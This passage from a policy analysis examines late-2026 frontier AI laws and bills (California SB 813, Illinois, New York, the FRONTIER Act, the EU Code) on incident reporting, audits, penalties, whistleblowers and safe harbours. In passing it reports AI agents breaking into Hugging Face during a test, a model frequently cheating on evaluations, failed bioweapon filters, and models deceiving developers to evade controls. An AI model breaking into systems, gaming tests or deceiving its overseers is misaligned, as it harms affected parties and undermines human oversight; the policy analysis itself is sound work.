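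The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a court hearing a claim for harm caused by AI to treat an audit that followed the identified standards as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an earlier draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the court would instead have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could prove otherwise. That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier.

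### What counts as an incident

The state laws define a reportable incident narrowly. In Illinois, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk that a single event will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A developer must also report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. California uses nearly the same definition.

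OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and nobody has reported any injuries. Under the Illinois definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The failure of Anthropic's biological-weapons filters would not have met the definition unless somebody had used the gap to cause harm. The EU's Code comes closer to covering the Hugging Face attack because it calls for an initial report of serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, although it is less clear how far this applies to unreleased models.

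A bill in Congress has a similar gap. Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems. The bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

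### How much the penalties deter

Suppose a developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover hides a result, and officials have a 10% chance of finding out. The EU's maximum fine would be €600 million, so the expected fine would be at most €60 million. If the developer cares only about money, the maximum fine would deter it unless it gained more than €60 million by hiding the result. California's maximum fine of $1 million would deter it only if the gain was below $100,000.

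A release is usually worth far more than $100,000, so the state fines alone are a weak deterrent. Most of the deterrent in these states comes from the publicity of a lawsuit by the attorney general and from how customers and investors would react. Injured people cannot sue a developer for violating the Illinois or New York act.

### Staff who speak

California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law. In Illinois, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or violation. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, tell them each month what the company has done in response, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee accuses a director, the company does not have to show that director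 the report.

New York's act has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company and recover legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The employee therefore has a remedy even if the attorney general doesn't pursue the case.

The protection has two limits. It covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a filter is off would have to rely on general employment law. The Illinois act also protects only reports to state officials, federal authorities, the employee's own superiors, and certain colleagues with authority to investigate the problem, which leaves out outside evaluators and auditors. An employee who feared dismissal for talking to an evaluator, as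 OpenAI staff did after the October dismissals, would gain little from this part of the act unless they went to an official instead.

A legislature could add a company's appointed auditor to the list. Employees could then tell the auditor which records to ask for. The extra risk of a leak would be small because the auditor already sees confidential material.

### Pledges and bills in Washington

Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, that covers internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI presented its limited November agreements as fulfilling the accord, which suggests that the accord requires little access.

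The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Rep. Jay Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan introduced in July, would go further than any of the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the developer's size:

- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ calculations would publish a report with each new model and tell a new federal official about critical safety incidents.
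- Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a licensed verification organization, with access to unredacted records at any time.

The verification organization would have to judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. This judgment is closer to what the public wants to know than whether the company followed its own procedures. It is also much harder to check, because two competent reviewers could agree on every test result and still weigh the benefits differently.

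If the organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model. This would give a developer a strong reason to withhold worrying evidence from its verifier, so the right to see records at any time would matter a great deal. The ordinary penalty, up to $1 million per violation per day, could deter more than the state fines. If a violation lasted 90 days before officials found it, the maximum penalty would be $90 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be at most $9 million.

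As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Its summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would keep state laws if they protect the public more than the federal one, but no new bill text had followed by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, the subject of METR's dispute with Anthropic.

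No federal law yet requires an AI developer to admit an auditor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, while the White House stays Republican.

Industry groups want one national standard. At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said conflicting state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a reasonable complaint about state AI laws in general, but a weak one against laws whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

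### Do duties produce more evidence, or less?

Supporters of legal duties argue that companies stop sharing voluntarily once it hurts them. Some evidence supports this. Average transparency scores fell in 2025, xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, and companies could leave METR's spring pilot unnoticed after a bad finding. But companies sometimes volunteer bad news. Anthropic disclosed its filter failure, and OpenAI approved a METR post that described frequent cheating by its model. Neither company appears to have lost a product over its disclosure, so these cases do not show what the companies would do with a result that threatened a major release.

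Anthropic's stock-market filing may be an example of a legal duty that worked. Securities law punishes misleading omissions in such filings, and in this one the company said it had crossed the line that it said in August it had not yet reached. Some of the difference must come from progress between the two documents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Bommasani and colleagues also argued for disclosure duties, because the industry had not agreed on transparency norms by itself. They drew on the history of consumer products and energy to argue that companies' disclosures should come with independent checks of their safety claims.

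Critics answer that companies will write whatever is safest in court, and the text of the laws gives some reason to expect this. Illinois penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a company that promises to test every model for 50 hours takes on a legal risk that a company promising "appropriate testing" avoids. The act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a vague sentence is harder to prove misleading than an exact figure. Illinois excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, which should protect an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong. A lawyer may still advise leaving the estimate out, because the company would have to defend its good faith in a lawsuit.

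There is little direct evidence on whether legal duties make AI developers' reports less specific. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the Illinois audits have not begun. A fair test would compare the same company's reports before and after a law takes effect.

The other criticism is that developers will search less if they must disclose what they find. Economic theory supports this for optional tests. Illinois's rule reduces the problem because it requires developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks, but not of every experiment their researchers try. Staff can therefore explore an unfamiliar danger without creating a duty to publish. A company could still move an awkward test out of its framework, but if the change was material, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which would give outsiders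 a chance to notice.

Incident reporting rules create a similar incentive. Illinois's 72-hour reporting deadline starts running when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and a company with poor monitoring may never learn enough to start it.

### Safe harbours for developers

A safe harbour protects people from punishment if they meet stated conditions. It could remove the penalty developers face for knowing about a flaw. In the earlier example, most of the harm from a flaw fell on other people. A developer earned 96 by launching every model untested, and the penalty left it 3.15 worse off if it tested.

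Suppose a court instead charged 500 for every flawed launch, except where the developer had tested the model properly and repaired it after it failed. An untested launch would then be worth 46 on average, so a developer that did not test would repair every model and earn 50. A developer that used the good internal test would earn 92.85, so testing would be worth 42.85 to it.

But a developer whose test passed every model would launch everything, pay nothing and earn 96, so the safe harbour would reward the worst test available. This protection works only if someone other than the developer decides what counts as proper testing. The standards California's agency must identify under SB 813 could eventually provide that definition. Even with a good test, people harmed by one of the few flawed models that passed would get no compensation.

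A narrower design protects only companies that report violations promptly. The US Environmental Protection Agency drops the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through their own regular audits, report it within 21 days and correct it. It can still recover any money they gained by breaking the rule. An AI regulator could offer the same terms for failed safeguards. Anthropic disclosed its filter failure publicly about four months after the gap closed, so it would have had to tell the regulator much sooner to qualify.

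### Safe harbours for independent researchers

Researchers who have no agreement with a company face a different risk. To test whether a model will help with an attack, they have to ask it for help, which can break the company's terms of use. The company could then close their accounts or threaten to sue. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators so that the public learns more than companies choose to disclose.

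Companies that sign the EU's Code promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent evaluators for testing a model they were given access to or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. The Illinois act has no equivalent provision.

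This would protect good-faith research without requiring the company to reveal any secrets. It would also reduce the pressure on evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, if the company keeps its promise. But the company would still control access, so a researcher with only a public account would learn nothing about unpublished scores or internal models.
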